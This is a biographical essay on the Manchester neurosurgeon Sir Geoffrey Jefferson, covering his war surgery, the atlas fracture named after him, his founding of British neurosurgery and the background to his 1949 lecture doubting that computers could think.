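# Sir Geoffrey Jefferson: Manchester neurosurgeon and early critic of machine thought

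## Medical training and war surgery, 1904–1919

Sir Geoffrey Jefferson (1886–1961) was an English neurosurgeon who spent most of his career in Manchester, where in 1939 he became Britain's first professor of neurosurgery. Historians of computing know him for one lecture, "The Mind of Mechanical Man", which he gave at the Royal College of Surgeons in London on 9 June 1949. In it he denied that the new electronic computers could think. Engineers at his university had built one of these computers, and the mathematician Alan Turing, who worked with it, replied to him in "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), the paper that introduced the Turing test. HistoryofMedicine.com's entry *JEFFERSON, Sir Geoffrey* credits the lecture with prompting Turing's paper. Jefferson came to the question from nearly forty years of work on the human brain, much of it on brains damaged by bullets, tumours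 and infection.

### Brain surgery before 1914

When Jefferson entered medical school in 1904, hardly anyone in Britain made a living from brain surgery. General surgeons did the operations alongside their other work, and most did them rarely. Even the surgeons who wrote the textbooks held general posts. *The Surgery of the Skull and Brain*, a 1912 manual by Rawling, lists him as surgeon in charge of out-patients at St Bartholomew's Hospital. *Some Points in the Surgery of the Brain and Its Membranes* lists Ballance as a surgeon at the National Hospital for the Paralysed and Epileptic, the main London hospital for nervous diseases, but also at St Thomas's, a general hospital.

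These men relied on localisation, the idea that particular functions of the mind or body depend on particular parts of the brain. Without it, a surgeon could open the skull under a visible wound or fracture, but had no way to locate a tumour beneath unbroken bone. In 1861 the French surgeon Paul Broca linked a patient's loss of speech to damage in the left frontal lobe. In 1870 Gustav Fritsch and Eduard Hitzig, in Berlin, passed weak electric currents into the exposed brains of dogs and found spots where the current moved a limb on the opposite side of the body. David Ferrier then mapped the brains of monkeys in much the same way. Doctors could use such maps to work out from a patient's symptoms where the disease was. If a patient's fits always began with a twitch of the right thumb, the disease probably lay near the spot in the left half of the brain that moved the thumb, and the surgeon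 should open the skull there.

William Macewen put this into practice in Glasgow in 1879, when he used the pattern of his patients' convulsions to choose where to operate and found a tumour in one case and a blood clot in another. Victor Horsley, who became a surgeon at the National Hospital in 1886, stimulated the brains of monkeys and apes and operated on people with epilepsy and tumours. The method was less reliable than these successes suggest. A growing tumour raises the pressure throughout the skull and can cause symptoms far from where it sits. Large parts of the brain produce no movement when electrically stimulated, so disease there could grow for a long time with little outward sign. X-rays, discovered in 1895, showed bone and metal but not soft tissue. Even after finding the right place, a surgeon still had to control the bleeding and keep the wound clean.

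### Manchester, London and British Columbia

Jefferson had a very good student record, though nothing in it suggested he would become a neurosurgeon. According to *Jefferson, Sir Geoffrey* (Royal College of Surgeons of England, 2014), he won a physiology prize at Manchester and, in 1907, the University of London's gold medal in anatomy. He studied in Manchester but sat the London examinations as an external candidate, earning his degrees in medicine and surgery in 1909 with a distinction in surgery. That December he became house surgeon, a resident junior post, to G. A. Wright at the Manchester Royal Infirmary, the city's main teaching hospital. His friend Harry Platt got the equivalent post under Sir William Thorburn, the only member of staff the College describes as a neurosurgeon.

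Jefferson next worked at a children's hospital in Chelsea under Herbert Waterhouse, who had himself worked under Macewen. Archives Hub's *Papers of and relating to Sir Geoffrey Jefferson*, the catalogue of his papers at the University of Manchester, records this link, which is the closest Jefferson came to a direct line of training from the pioneers. Waterhouse later played a larger part in Jefferson's career, in connection with Russia.

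The stronger influence was Grafton Elliot Smith, an Australian who held the Manchester chair of anatomy. He was an authority on the evolution of the brain and had published his own map of the human cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, in 1907. In 1911 he took on Jefferson and Platt as demonstrators, the junior teachers who guide students through dissection. He set them to work on the parotid gland, a salivary gland in front of the ear, and they wrote a joint paper on it. Jefferson also studied the sulci, the grooves between the folds of the cortex. In his Royal Society memoir, *Geoffrey Jefferson, 1886-1961*, the neurologist Francis Walshe (1961) traced Jefferson's lifelong interest in the nervous system to this work. The College counts two papers on the cerebrum from these years, and Wellcome Collection's *Geoffrey Jefferson* lists one from 1914, "The parietal area", on the region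 towards the top and back of the brain.

Localisation depends on the brain's grooves. An experimenter can assign a function to an area only if he can say where the area begins and ends, and the grooves are his landmarks. They vary from one brain to the next, and a surgeon sees only the few that lie under the opening he has made. Jefferson learned this anatomy before he had to rely on it in surgery. In the obituary *Sir Geoffrey Jefferson*, T. P. Morley of Toronto dated Jefferson's first serious thoughts of a career in brain surgery to this period, but added that he did not settle on it until some years later.

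Jefferson gained the College's fellowship, which a surgeon needed for a senior post, in 1911. The College gives the date as 8 June, and Walshe gives the same year. Archives Hub has 1913, probably through confusion with the London degree of Master of Surgery, which he took that year with the gold medal.

Jefferson won a medal but did not get a hospital appointment. Walshe explained that an ambitious young surgeon needed a place on the staff of a teaching hospital, and that none was vacant when Jefferson was ready for one. Jefferson and his wife Gertrude Flumerfelt, a Canadian doctor who had trained with him at Manchester, instead set up in general practice in British Columbia, where there was too little surgery to satisfy him.

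Sources disagree about when Jefferson left Canada. Walshe wrote that the couple returned "speedily" after war broke out in August 1914, and the College's account gives the same timing. Science Museum Group's *Jefferson, Geoffrey* dates the return to 1916. The later date is better supported, because Archives Hub records the birth of a daughter in Canada in 1915. It also lists the death of Jefferson's father that year among the things that unsettled him there and led him to write to Waterhouse about work in London or Europe.

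### Petrograd and Lutsk, 1916–1917

Waterhouse had by then helped to found the Anglo-Russian Hospital in Petrograd, as St Petersburg was then called, and he got Jefferson a place on its staff. According to Morley, Jefferson liked to quote a friend's remark that getting on in life is easy because of "such a powerful suction that pulls you forward". Morley thought the suction that pulled Jefferson into neurosurgery came from Waterhouse.

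The hospital was a British gift to an ally. Allan (2016) recounts in *The 100th Anniversary of the Anglo-Russian Hospital in St Petersburg, Russia* that the Foreign Office proposed it, public subscription and a large Red Cross donation paid for it, and the organisers spent the last weeks of 1915 turning a palace into wards. It opened on 1 February 1916. By October the base hospital and its field camps had treated more than 6,000 patients. Whonamedit's *Sir Geoffrey Jefferson* lists three mobile hospitals at the front in addition to the one in the capital. Jefferson worked both at the base hospital in Petrograd and at the front in Lutsk, now in western Ukraine, which the Russian army retook in its summer offensive of 1916.

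*Sir Geoffrey Jefferson*, a short biography from the American Congress of Neurological Surgeons (CNS), dates his assignment to Petrograd to 1915, which is almost certainly too early. His papers include a sheet in Russian dated 15 April 1916, which Archives Hub's *Travel document* describes as presumably a permit for five nurses and two surgeons, including Jefferson, to enter Russia.

The sources also disagree about when Jefferson joined the Royal Army Medical Corps. According to the College, he joined before going to Russia and served first at the 2nd Western General Hospital in Manchester. According to the Archives Hub, he worked at that hospital in 1917, after his time in Russia, and joined the Corps in 1918. The second order is more likely because the Petrograd hospital was a charitable venture and a surgeon didn't need a commission to work there.

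In May 1917, two months after the fall of the Tsar, Jefferson read his first paper on a purely neurological subject to a Russian surgical society named after the Russian military surgeon Nikolai Pirogov. He had removed a rifle bullet from the right lobe of the cerebellum, the part at the lower back of the brain that helps to coordinate movement. The *British Journal of Surgery* published the three-page report the same year, under a title that also described the case as illustrating "the spontaneous movement of a bullet in the brain".

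The case was of general interest because the bullet had moved. Brain tissue is soft, especially where a bullet has torn it, and metal is much denser, so a bullet can shift after it has come to rest. A surgeon who relies on an old X-ray may then cut through healthy brain towards a place the bullet has left. Jefferson had only one patient to report, so he could show that this happens but not how often. Writers on migrating bullets were still citing his paper more than eighty years later.

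### Boulogne, 1918

Jefferson got his main training in head wounds in France, where the army sent him to the 14th General Hospital at Wimereux, just outside Boulogne, and in 1918 put him in charge of all its head injuries. Hedley-Whyte and Milamed (2020), in *War Neurosurgery*, estimate that head wounds made up about seven per cent of battle casualties in both world wars, and that Jefferson had more than 100 neurosurgical cases under his care in 1918. A civilian surgeon in Britain was unlikely to see so many brain injuries in so short a time.

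The claim that Jefferson's was the first British neurosurgical unit is doubtful. The surgeon Percy Sargent and the neurologist Gordon Holmes had worked together on head wounds at Boulogne earlier in the war, and in 1916 they published a report on how such patients fared later. Other army doctors had compiled case series, one of ninety-five cases in 1915 and a later one of 656. By 1918 Jefferson was joining an active field, though its best-known British figure, Horsley, had died of heatstroke in Mesopotamia in July 1916.

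Infection made these wounds difficult to treat. A bullet or shell fragment drives splinters of skull, hair and dirt into the brain, and whatever stays there can start an abscess. Searching thoroughly for the fragments may destroy healthy tissue, but stopping early may leave a splinter that kills the patient a month later. Walshe wrote that Jefferson had to treat such men within "narrow limits", without sulphonamides (the first drugs effective against common bacterial infections), antibiotics or blood transfusions. He may have overstated the lack of transfusions, since Hedley-Whyte and Milamed list whole blood among the advances that cut deaths in France, along with specialist surgery and trained nurses closer to the front. Both accounts could be right if the blood went mainly to the forward hospitals and little of it reached the coast.

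The neighbouring unit belonged to Harvey Cushing of Harvard, the leading brain surgeon in the United States. Cushing cleared the track of the wound completely. He washed and sucked out the pulped brain through a soft rubber tube, felt with the tube for splinters of bone, and closed the scalp. He reported that the death rate among his patients fell from over half to under a third in three months of 1917. Hedley-Whyte and Milamed go further, crediting Cushing and the Belfast surgeon Andrew Fullerton, helped by blood and nursing, with halving Allied mortality in France. That is a large effect to attribute to two men, and Cushing's figures cover only his own patients.

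Carey (2011) reviewed the wartime literature and concluded that in this method Cushing "merely followed" principles that surgeons on the Continent had already worked out. If Carey is right, Jefferson learned the best European practice of the day at Boulogne, some of it through Cushing. Cushing's influence in France may well have helped strengthen Jefferson's determination to become a neurosurgeon, as Morley believed.

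### The 1919 paper and the patients who came back

Jefferson returned to England in 1919 with a collection of injured brains. He studied them and published his findings that year in the *British Journal of Surgery* in a twenty-eight-page paper, "The Physiological Pathology of Gunshot Wounds of the Head". As the title indicates, the paper dealt with how a wound disturbs the brain's function as well as how it tears the tissue.

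By examining brain specimens, doctors could see damage that at the bedside they had to infer from what the patient could no longer do. They could compare it with the notes made in life and find any splinter or abscess that the operation had missed. But the specimens came only from men who had died. Doctors could learn from them how head wounds killed, but could not tell from specimens alone whether operating saved more patients than leaving the wound alone. To answer that, they also had to count the survivors and follow them for some years.

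Some of the survivors later became Jefferson's patients. His case files for 1927 to 1940 are still in Manchester, and Rylands Collections' *Neurosurgery & Long-term Medical Effects of WWI* (2017) describes several veterans in them. One man had been shot in the temple and had suffered fits ever since. In 1928 he developed an abscess on the right side of the brain, and he died that December after Jefferson's team tried to drain it. Another had fits caused by a hand grenade, and X-rays still showed its fragments in his head in 1953. Jefferson could not help him with surgery and sent him home on medical treatment. About three years later the fits stopped on their own.

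A third man had lost his left leg on the Somme in 1916. He felt the missing foot as soon as he woke from the amputation, at first without pain. By 1937 the phantom limb hurt so badly that he had thought of suicide. Jefferson cut the nerve pathways that carry pain from the limb. The pain died down, though the man could still feel the missing leg, and within a few months the pain returned. Jefferson had a long-standing interest in phantom limbs, and Archives Hub's *Amputations* lists a notebook and a file of his on amputation cases from 1917 to 1927.

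## Making neurosurgery a specialty in Manchester, 1919–1951

When Jefferson left the army in 1919, few surgeons in Britain had seen as many injured brains, but hardly any hospital post would have let him specialise in them. He needed his own beds, assistants he could train, colleagues elsewhere who did the same work, and a university post with laboratories. Getting these took him twenty years, and the new department he had campaigned for opened only in 1950, a year before he retired.

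American surgeons were ahead. Harvey Cushing had argued for a separate field in a 1904 paper, "The Special Field of Neurological Surgery". Dobran and Muresanu (2024), in *The 20th century*, credit him with the first charts that tracked a patient's pulse, breathing and temperature throughout an operation. In 1919 Cushing presented his results with brain tumours to the American College of Surgeons, and the chairman, William Mayo, told the audience that they had "witnessed the birth of a new specialty". Alexander and Patterson, in *The Society of Neurological Surgeons*, trace the society's founding in Boston in 1920 to this meeting.

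### Salford and Boston

Salford Royal Hospital appointed Jefferson an honorary assistant surgeon in May 1919. Honorary posts were unpaid, and the surgeons who held them lived on their private fees. The job was in general surgery, but it gave him more room for neurological cases than he had had before. He also treated head injuries and general cases at Grangethorpe, a Ministry of Pensions hospital, and did consulting work at two other hospitals. From 1920 he lectured at the university on the applied anatomy of the nervous system.

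Accounts differ on when Jefferson first went to Boston to see Cushing. The Royal College of Surgeons of England says he went straight from the army and returned in 1919, and Morley also put the visit before the Salford job. King (2017), in *A History of the Society of British Neurological Surgeons*, dates it to 1924, as does Archives Hub. The later date fits better, because Jefferson was still treating patients overseas in January 1919 and had the Salford post by May. King adds that Jefferson visited the Harvard unit in France during the war but missed Cushing, who was ill. Jefferson therefore probably learned Cushing's wartime methods from others, and may not have watched him operate until 1924.

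Cushing operated slowly and with great care, a method that Percy Sargent of the National Hospital in London openly criticised. A surgeon who worked with Sargent remembered him taking out a tumour with his finger and packing the hole to stop the bleeding. The neurologist Francis Walshe called Cushing's method "a triumph of technique over reason". Jefferson stayed close to Cushing until Cushing died in 1939, and started a British society partly because Cushing encouraged him.

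### The Jefferson fracture

Jefferson's name is attached to a fracture of the atlas, the topmost vertebra of the neck. In *Fracture of the Atlas Vertebra*, published in the *British Journal of Surgery* in 1920, he described four cases and reviewed forty-two reported by others. The atlas is a ring of bone that supports the skull and surrounds the spinal cord. Two thick blocks, the lateral masses, form its sides, and thinner arches join them at the front and back. Unlike other vertebrae, the atlas has no solid body to bear weight.

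Jefferson's first patient was an airman who flew into telegraph wires at about 120 miles an hour on New Year's Day 1919 and landed on his head. He woke twelve hours later feeling "very fit" apart from a stiff, sore neck. An X-ray showed two breaks in the back arch of his atlas. He spent two months in a plaster bed and recovered almost completely. The second patient had a bullet wound through one lateral mass. The other two cases were museum specimens, one from a man whose horse had thrown and killed him.

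Jefferson explained the fracture by following the force of a fall down through the bones:

1. The top of the head hits the ground, and the force travels through the skull to the two rounded knobs at its base, the occipital condyles, which rest on the atlas.
2. Because the atlas has no body, the whole force has to pass through the lateral masses. The rest of the spine, with the weight of the trunk behind it, pushes back from the other side.
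3. The joint surfaces above and below each lateral mass slope, so that the block is a wedge with its thick side facing outwards. Squeezing a wedge from above and below drives it towards its thick side, and the two lateral masses move apart.
4. The arches that hold them together stretch and snap at their thinnest points, close to the lateral masses. The back arch usually goes first, because a groove for an artery and a nerve thins it on each side.

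The atlas therefore breaks because the blow pulls the ring apart. Jefferson's count supported this. Leaving out gunshot wounds, he found the back arch broken in twenty-five cases, the front arch in sixteen and the lateral masses in only seven. If the force had crushed the bone, the lateral masses should have broken most often, since they take all the load. He considered two other mechanisms, both of which needed the head to be bent far back, and rejected them because most patients had fallen on the top of the head.

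Jefferson had no experiment to support his explanation. Stephen Smith had earlier dropped corpses on their heads and failed to break either of the top two vertebrae. The idea was not entirely new, either. Vincenzo Quercioli, a surgeon in Siena, had compared the lateral masses to wedges in 1908, after dissecting the neck of a man who had fallen out of an olive tree. Jefferson listed Quercioli's case in his table but called his own account of the mechanism new, and it is hard to tell how much he owed to Quercioli. Radiopaedia, an online reference work for radiologists, still describes the condyles being driven into the lateral masses, typically when someone dives head first into shallow water. It defines the original Jefferson fracture as a break in four places, two in each arch. Quercioli's case fits that description, but none of Jefferson's own four cases does.

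The mechanism also explained why so many patients lived. The ring is wide, and when it bursts the fragments move outwards, away from the cord. Jefferson had expected the injury to be almost always fatal, but twenty-one of the forty-six patients recovered (45.7 per cent) and only four died on the spot. His percentage is a poor guide to a patient's chances, because museum specimens come from people who have died, and doctors without good X-rays must have missed the fracture in many survivors. Jefferson thought it was far more common than the literature suggested. He told surgeons to suspect it after any blow to the head that left the neck rigid, to insist on sharp X-rays, and usually to treat it with plaster. He counted only two patients who had surgery, both of whom died, but his table includes a third whose paralysis improved after an operation.

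### A clot in a limb artery

Jefferson's next "first" was an embolectomy, an operation unrelated to the nervous system. The surgeon removes a clot that has formed elsewhere, often in the heart, and travelled in the blood until it blocks an artery. The limb beyond the blockage goes cold and begins to die, so the surgeon has to open the artery, remove the clot and stitch the vessel closed within hours.

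Jefferson performed the first successful embolectomy in Britain, which Archives Hub dates to 1924 and HistoryofMedicine.com lists under 1925. Both are probably right, since his *Report of a Successful Case of Embolectomy*, which included a review of earlier cases, appeared in the *British Medical Journal* on 28 November 1925. Surgeons in France and Sweden had succeeded in 1911 and 1912, so Jefferson's contribution was to show that the operation could also work in a British hospital. The operation also shows that he was still far from specialising in neurosurgery.

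### Four beds and a dinner

In 1926, on his second attempt, Jefferson became honorary neurological surgeon to the Manchester Royal Infirmary, with four beds. According to Hope (2019), in *Sir Geoffrey Jefferson, a father of the SBNS, a remarkable life*, this was just before the Society of British Neurological Surgeons was founded at a dinner at the Athenaeum Club in London on 2 December. Hope knew of no other neurosurgical society in Europe at the time.

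The society was largely Jefferson's idea, though he gave half the credit to Adams McConnell of Dublin. Sir Charles Ballance, then about seventy, paid for the dinner and became the first president. The guests included the brain-mapper David Ferrier and Jefferson's old teacher Elliot Smith. King thinks Jefferson wanted to tie the society to laboratory science from the beginning.

Neurosurgery was still barely a specialty. Of the fourteen founding members, one was an orthopaedic surgeon, another was mainly interested in the adrenal gland, and several ran general surgical practices. Jefferson drew on the rules of the American society and the British Orthopaedic Association when he wrote the constitution. It provided for two meetings a year, and a member who missed three in a row lost his place. Jefferson served as secretary until 1952 and as president twice, in 1934–36 and 1954–56.

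Members operated in front of one another, and the results were often dismal. In the minutes of the first ten meetings, King found thirteen operations in which a surgeon opened the skull to look for a tumour. The surgeons found nothing in seven of them and probably nothing in an eighth. They found the tumour in four cases but removed it in only two. In Paris in 1930, the French surgeon Clovis Vincent operated on a spinal tumour under local anaesthetic and had to give up. Jefferson wrote in the minutes that Vincent was "unsympathetic to the patient's screams of pain" and added, "I was disgusted".

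These were among the most experienced men in the country, so their failures show the limits of locating a tumour from symptoms. X-ray methods helped. When the society visited Stockholm in 1935, Herbert Olivecrona removed several tumours in two mornings, working with a radiologist who was expert at X-raying the brain's fluid-filled cavities, which a tumour pushes out of shape. Jefferson was impressed enough to write to Cushing about it.

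### Tumours and aneurysms

Jefferson's case notes from the Infirmary survive for patients admitted between 1926 and 1940. Archives Hub's *Geoffrey Jefferson Case Notes* records 2,576 files, including many cases of pituitary tumours and aneurysms. Both conditions had interested him since his early years at Salford.

Pituitary tumours and aneurysms belong together because they can occur in the same place. The pituitary is a small gland hanging from the underside of the brain in a pocket of bone. The nerves from the eyes cross just above it. The carotid arteries, which supply the brain, run on either side of it, as do the nerves that move the eyes and carry feeling from the face. A tumour growing out of the pocket presses on the crossing and takes away part of the patient's sight. An aneurysm, a weak spot that has ballooned in the wall of an artery, can do the same if it forms there. A surgeon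 who mistakes an aneurysm for a tumour and cuts into it may kill the patient.

According to King, Jefferson wrote about aneurysms in the head mainly as growing lumps that press on what lies next to them, whereas most doctors now think of them as something that bursts. He was still lecturing in 1953 on the damage they do to the optic pathways. His work on pituitary tumours dealt especially with the invasive kind, which a surgeon can't remove cleanly because they grow into the surrounding tissue instead of pushing it aside. Morley thought all this work, along with Jefferson's papers on tumours of the optic and trigeminal nerves, came from a single interest in what disease near the pituitary does to the patient.

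Treatment of aneurysms lagged behind diagnosis. At the society's Manchester meeting in 1927, Wilfred Trotter recommended treating an aneurysm by tying off the carotid arteries in the neck, presumably on one side only. Norman Dott of Edinburgh later opened the skull and wrapped an aneurysm in muscle. In the notes of a patient admitted in 1939, Jefferson claimed the first clipping of an aneurysm in Britain. In this operation, the surgeon closes the aneurysm's neck with a small metal clip and leaves the artery open. Nothing in the catalogue independently confirms his claim.

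He was bolder with tumours inside the brain itself. In the 1930s and 1940s he argued for lobectomy, the removal of a whole lobe along with the tumour in it, and the files include at least twenty operations on the frontal lobes. In 1931 he also reported the first British operation for glossopharyngeal neuralgia, a stabbing pain in the throat and ear that surgeons relieve by cutting the nerve responsible. He demonstrated the procedure to visiting Americans in London in 1935.

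### Thirty-four beds and a chair

George Rowbotham became Jefferson's chief assistant in 1930, but the Infirmary was still short of space. In 1933 Jefferson accepted an honorary post at the National Hospital in London, which Morley called unprecedented for a surgeon who lived in the provinces. He could give it one day a fortnight. He took the train to Euston on Wednesday evening, examined patients until midnight, operated on Thursday and went home that night.

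The Infirmary gave him a full department of thirty-four beds in 1934, and he resigned from Salford the next year. He became professor in 1939, according to Morley, Archives Hub, the Congress of Neurological Surgeons and *Who was Sir Geoffrey Jefferson?* (2022), from Manchester's Geoffrey Jefferson Brain Research Centre. The Royal College of Surgeons of England wrongly implies that he became professor at the same time as these earlier changes.

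Jefferson had been considering a full-time job at the National Hospital in London when Manchester offered him a personal chair, created for him rather than for the department, along with staff, research facilities and permission to keep his private practice. The possibility that he would leave for London may have helped him get the chair, which was the first in neurosurgery in Britain.

Hugh Cairns, an Australian who had trained with Cushing, could also be called the founder of British neurosurgery. Attwood, De Luca and colleagues (2019), in *Sir Hugh Cairns*, call him the first full-time neurosurgeon in Britain. He set up a specialist unit at the London Hospital in the late 1920s, while Jefferson was still doing general surgery at Salford. Cairns also became a professor first, at Oxford, but his chair was in surgery as a whole, so Jefferson was still Britain's first professor of neurosurgery.

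### The Second World War

The two men were close friends. According to King, the government asked both in early 1939 to plan neurosurgical services for the coming war. That August the society met at Oxford to discuss penetrating head wounds, and Jefferson noted that he was the only person in the room who had treated such wounds in the previous war.

Cairns joined the army in 1940 and ran the military side. Doctors at his head injuries hospital in an Oxford college treated more than 13,000 servicemen and women. Jefferson, as adviser to the Ministry of Health, was responsible for civilians. He helped to set up twelve head centres around the country so that air-raid victims with broken skulls could reach a surgeon who could treat them, and he worked on training new neurosurgeons. In 1940 he also joined the Medical Research Council's Brain Injuries Committee, on which Cairns also served. Morley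 recalled that this work required exhausting travel when Jefferson had the least help on his own wards.

The war enlarged the specialty faster than twenty years of persuasion had. Neurosurgical beds rose from about 30 to 145 in the north-west of England, and from 85 to at least 450 in London. Between 1940 and 1945, fourteen centres admitted 32,491 patients, not counting battle casualties. Brain surgeons had often heard that their cases were too rare to justify separate departments, and they could now answer with these figures. A committee of the society, with Cairns as president and Jefferson as secretary, used them in a report written as the National Health Service approached. The committee asked for units of fifty beds in general hospitals linked to universities, much like the one in Manchester, and for four years' training in neurosurgery and related subjects after a year of general surgery.

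### Honours and last years

Jefferson became a Commander of the Order of the British Empire (CBE) in 1943. The College's entry wrongly gives the same year for his knighthood, which he received in June 1950.

The Royal Society, Britain's academy of science, elected Jefferson a fellow in March 1947. The College calls this "a rare distinction for one who had done no experimental research". The society usually chose people who had made laboratory discoveries, and few practising surgeons had time for laboratory work, though Trotter had been elected before him. Jefferson drew his evidence from patients, specimens and other doctors' records. He studied aneurysms much as he had studied the atlas, by collecting cases and using anatomy to explain what he saw. The fellowship suggests that physiologists found this useful even though he had not tested his explanations by experiment.

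In 1945 the university made him professor of neurological surgery and director of its neurological laboratories. The Infirmary's new department opened in 1950, and he retired in 1951. By then he had also received the Lister Medal, the occasion for his lecture on computers. He sat on the Medical Research Council, which distributed government money for research, from 1948 to 1952, and was the first chairman of its Clinical Research Board from 1953 to 1959.

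Jefferson travelled widely in retirement despite poor health, and in 1957 he presided over the first International Congress of Neurosurgery in Brussels. In 1958 he gave the first lecture in memory of Cairns, who had died in 1952 aged fifty-six. He had heart trouble on the way to America in 1960. He died of a heart attack in Manchester on 28 January 1961 according to Archives Hub, or on 29 January according to the College and Morley.

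## How a surgeon came to speak about computers in 1949

Jefferson was sixty-three and two years from retirement when he gave "The Mind of Mechanical Man". He was not an engineer and acknowledged relying on others for what he knew about the new machines. But he had been interested in the brain and the mind for most of his career, and colleagues at his university had just built a computer. The Lister Medal then brought him a large medical audience and a free choice of subject.

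### Brain and mind

Besides his clinical papers, Jefferson wrote essays that others called philosophical. He avoided that word and called them "general", according to Morley's obituary, *Sir Geoffrey Jefferson*. Some were lives of pioneers in neurology. In others, which he called "Reflections", he discussed localisation, the search for the place and mechanism of consciousness, and what new laboratory techniques meant for theories of how the brain works. Morley thought Jefferson knew he was not a philosopher in the academic sense. He had a local audience for these subjects in the Manchester Literary and Philosophical Society, which he joined in January 1943 and led as president from 1952 to 1954.

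Head injuries made consciousness a practical question, since a blow can knock someone out without leaving a wound that a surgeon can see. Doctors between the wars used "concussion" for a brief loss of consciousness without lasting damage, and many of them attributed the headaches that followed to neurosis. *The Place of Post-Traumatic Amnesia in the Assessment of Blunt Head Trauma* recounts that the London surgeon Wilfred Trotter disagreed. He suggested that even a minor injury temporarily narrows the brain's small blood vessels and so harms the tissue. If he was right, a patient could suffer for months from damage too small to detect.

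Jefferson's operations on the frontal lobes raised a different problem. If localisation was right, a patient who lost a lobe should lose a specific function, but nobody could say which. Kolb (2022), in *Brenda Milner*, writes that very little was known about the human frontal lobes even at mid-century, and that most researchers thought they had no key role in cognition. He dates the first systematic study of what patients lose after such operations to 1964. In 1949, then, a surgeon could remove a large part of the brain but had no agreed way to measure the effect on the mind.

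Jefferson concluded that the mind depends on the brain, and that nobody yet knew how. *Machines will think*, a thesis on Turing's imitation game (Gonçalves, 2020), quotes the lecture at length on this point. Jefferson doubted that "a supernatural agency is the basis of mental process", and cited the biologist T. H. Huxley, who in 1870 had described thoughts as the expression of "molecular changes in the matter of life". But he called the mind "amorphous and elusive", and thought science was far from able to give a complete account of its relation to the brain. His objection to thinking machines therefore didn't rest on a belief in an immaterial soul.

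He did write about the soul, though, in an essay on the French philosopher René Descartes. Descartes held that the mind is not made of matter, so he needed a place where it could act on the body. He chose the pineal, a small gland deep in the brain. Most parts of the brain come in pairs, but there is only one pineal. Descartes reasoned that we see with two eyes yet have a single thought of what we see, so the two impressions must meet somewhere.

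The Turing Archive's *AMT/B/44*, a catalogue entry for two of Jefferson's papers that Turing had owned, lists the essay as "René Descartes on the localisation of the soul" and dates it September 1949. That was three months after the lecture, but Jefferson had probably done much of the reading by June, because he also discussed the pineal gland in the lecture. He said there that Descartes should have put the soul in the speech areas of the dominant hemisphere, the half of the brain (usually the left) that controls language. The remark is partly a joke, but it rests on the kind of evidence that Broca had used.

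Jefferson's history of localisation came later still, in the Journal of Neurology, Neurosurgery and Psychiatry in May 1953. It was titled "The Prodromes to Cortical Localization", a prodrome being an early sign of an illness. The history and the Descartes essay are mainly evidence of where his interest led. His earlier work under Elliot Smith on the grooves of the cortex and his 1919 paper on head wounds are better evidence of how it began.

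### The Manchester computer

The mathematician Max Newman started the Manchester computer project. During the war he had organised the use of Colossus, an electronic machine for breaking German ciphers, and in 1945 he became professor of pure mathematics at Manchester. He wanted a computer for problems in algebra and topology. The Royal Society granted £35,000 for salaries and construction, or about a million pounds in later money, according to *Machines and Men's Minds*, a page of the Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook by Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges.

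Newman left the engineering to F. C. Williams and his assistant Tom Kilburn. Williams, a radar specialist, became professor of electrical engineering at Manchester in late 1946. He had found a way to store binary digits, or bits, as spots of electric charge on the screen of a cathode-ray tube, the kind used in early televisions. The charge leaks away in a fraction of a second, so the circuits have to keep reading and rewriting each spot.

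With this store Williams and Kilburn could keep a program in the same place as the numbers it worked on. An operator could give the machine a new task by changing the contents of the store, without rewiring the machine. Turing had described a machine of this general kind in 1936, as a piece of pure mathematics. It could in principle carry out any calculation that someone could break down into elementary instructions.

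The first machine ran on 21 June 1948. Its store held only 1,024 bits, enough for 128 letters of text at eight bits a letter. Williams and Kilburn wrote in *Nature* that it was "purely experimental" and too small "to be of mathematical value". By the time of Jefferson's lecture they had enlarged it, and the new version had been working since about April 1949.

Turing came to Manchester in 1948. He had been designing a computer at the National Physical Laboratory, the government's laboratory near London, but gave up hope that it would be built soon. Newman offered him a job in March and he accepted in May. The grant paid his salary, and his title was deputy director of the computing laboratory. According to Hodges, he directed very little, but he organised the programming.

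In 1949 Newman looked for a problem that would show off the machine, and chose the search for large prime numbers. He used Mersenne numbers, which are one less than a power of two and so have the form 2^p − 1. A few of them are prime. The largest known prime was 2^127 − 1, a record that had stood since 1876, when the French mathematician Édouard Lucas found a quick test for such numbers. In its modern form, for any odd prime p, the test goes like this:

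1. Start with 4.
2. Square the number and subtract 2.
3. Divide the result by 2^p − 1 and keep only the remainder.
4. Go through steps 2 and 3 a total of p − 2 times. If the last remainder is zero, 2^p − 1 is prime.

For 2^5 − 1, which is 31, three rounds give 14, 8 and 0, so 31 is prime. With large numbers the arithmetic is far too long to do by hand, but every round is the same, which suits a computer. The Manchester group ran one program, and Turing then wrote a faster one, but neither found a new prime. The next one, 2^521 − 1, was out of the machine's range and was not found until 1952. It takes up 521 bits, over half of the original store, and its square would not have fitted.

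The newspapers covered the search anyway. The search was a feat of engineering, but readers would have learned little from it about whether the machine could think, because the machine had applied over and over a rule that a mathematician had worked out seventy years earlier.

### "Electronic brains"

The public had been hearing much larger claims since 1946. At the end of October that year, Lord Mountbatten, the wartime commander in South-East Asia, gave a speech to radio engineers, and newspapers took up the phrase "electronic brain". Douglas Hartree, a Cambridge physicist who used calculating machines in his research, protested in *The Times* on 7 November.

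Hartree supported the building of computers. When the Royal Society asked for advice on Newman's application, the director of the National Physical Laboratory opposed it because he thought his own machine would be enough for the whole country, but Hartree argued successfully for the grant. He disliked the suggestion, however, that a machine could think for itself. In his 1949 book, which Gonçalves quotes in *Can machines think?*, he wrote that "all the thinking has to be done beforehand" by the designer and the operator. He allowed that someone might one day build equipment that could learn, and called this an exciting question.

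Hartree also had a political worry, telling *The Daily Telegraph* in an interview published the same day as his protest that the fashion for belittling human reason "leads straight to Nazism". The reporter had also spoken to Turing, who expected that in perhaps thirty years it would be as easy to ask a machine a question as to ask a man.

Jefferson's lecture has much in common with Hartree's protest, but it is hard to show that Jefferson drew on it. Hartree's book came out at about the time of the lecture, probably too late for Jefferson to use, though he could have read Hartree's letter in *The Times*.

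Jefferson certainly read Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician whose *Cybernetics*, published in October 1948, named the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Wiener's central idea was feedback. A thermostat compares a room's temperature with the set temperature and turns the heating on or off to reduce the difference. Similarly, a person reaching for a cup watches the hand and corrects its path. Wiener thought that engineers and physiologists could describe both in the same terms. He also wrote, citing Turing's 1936 paper, that the logic of the machine resembles human logic, and he suggested that machines could learn.

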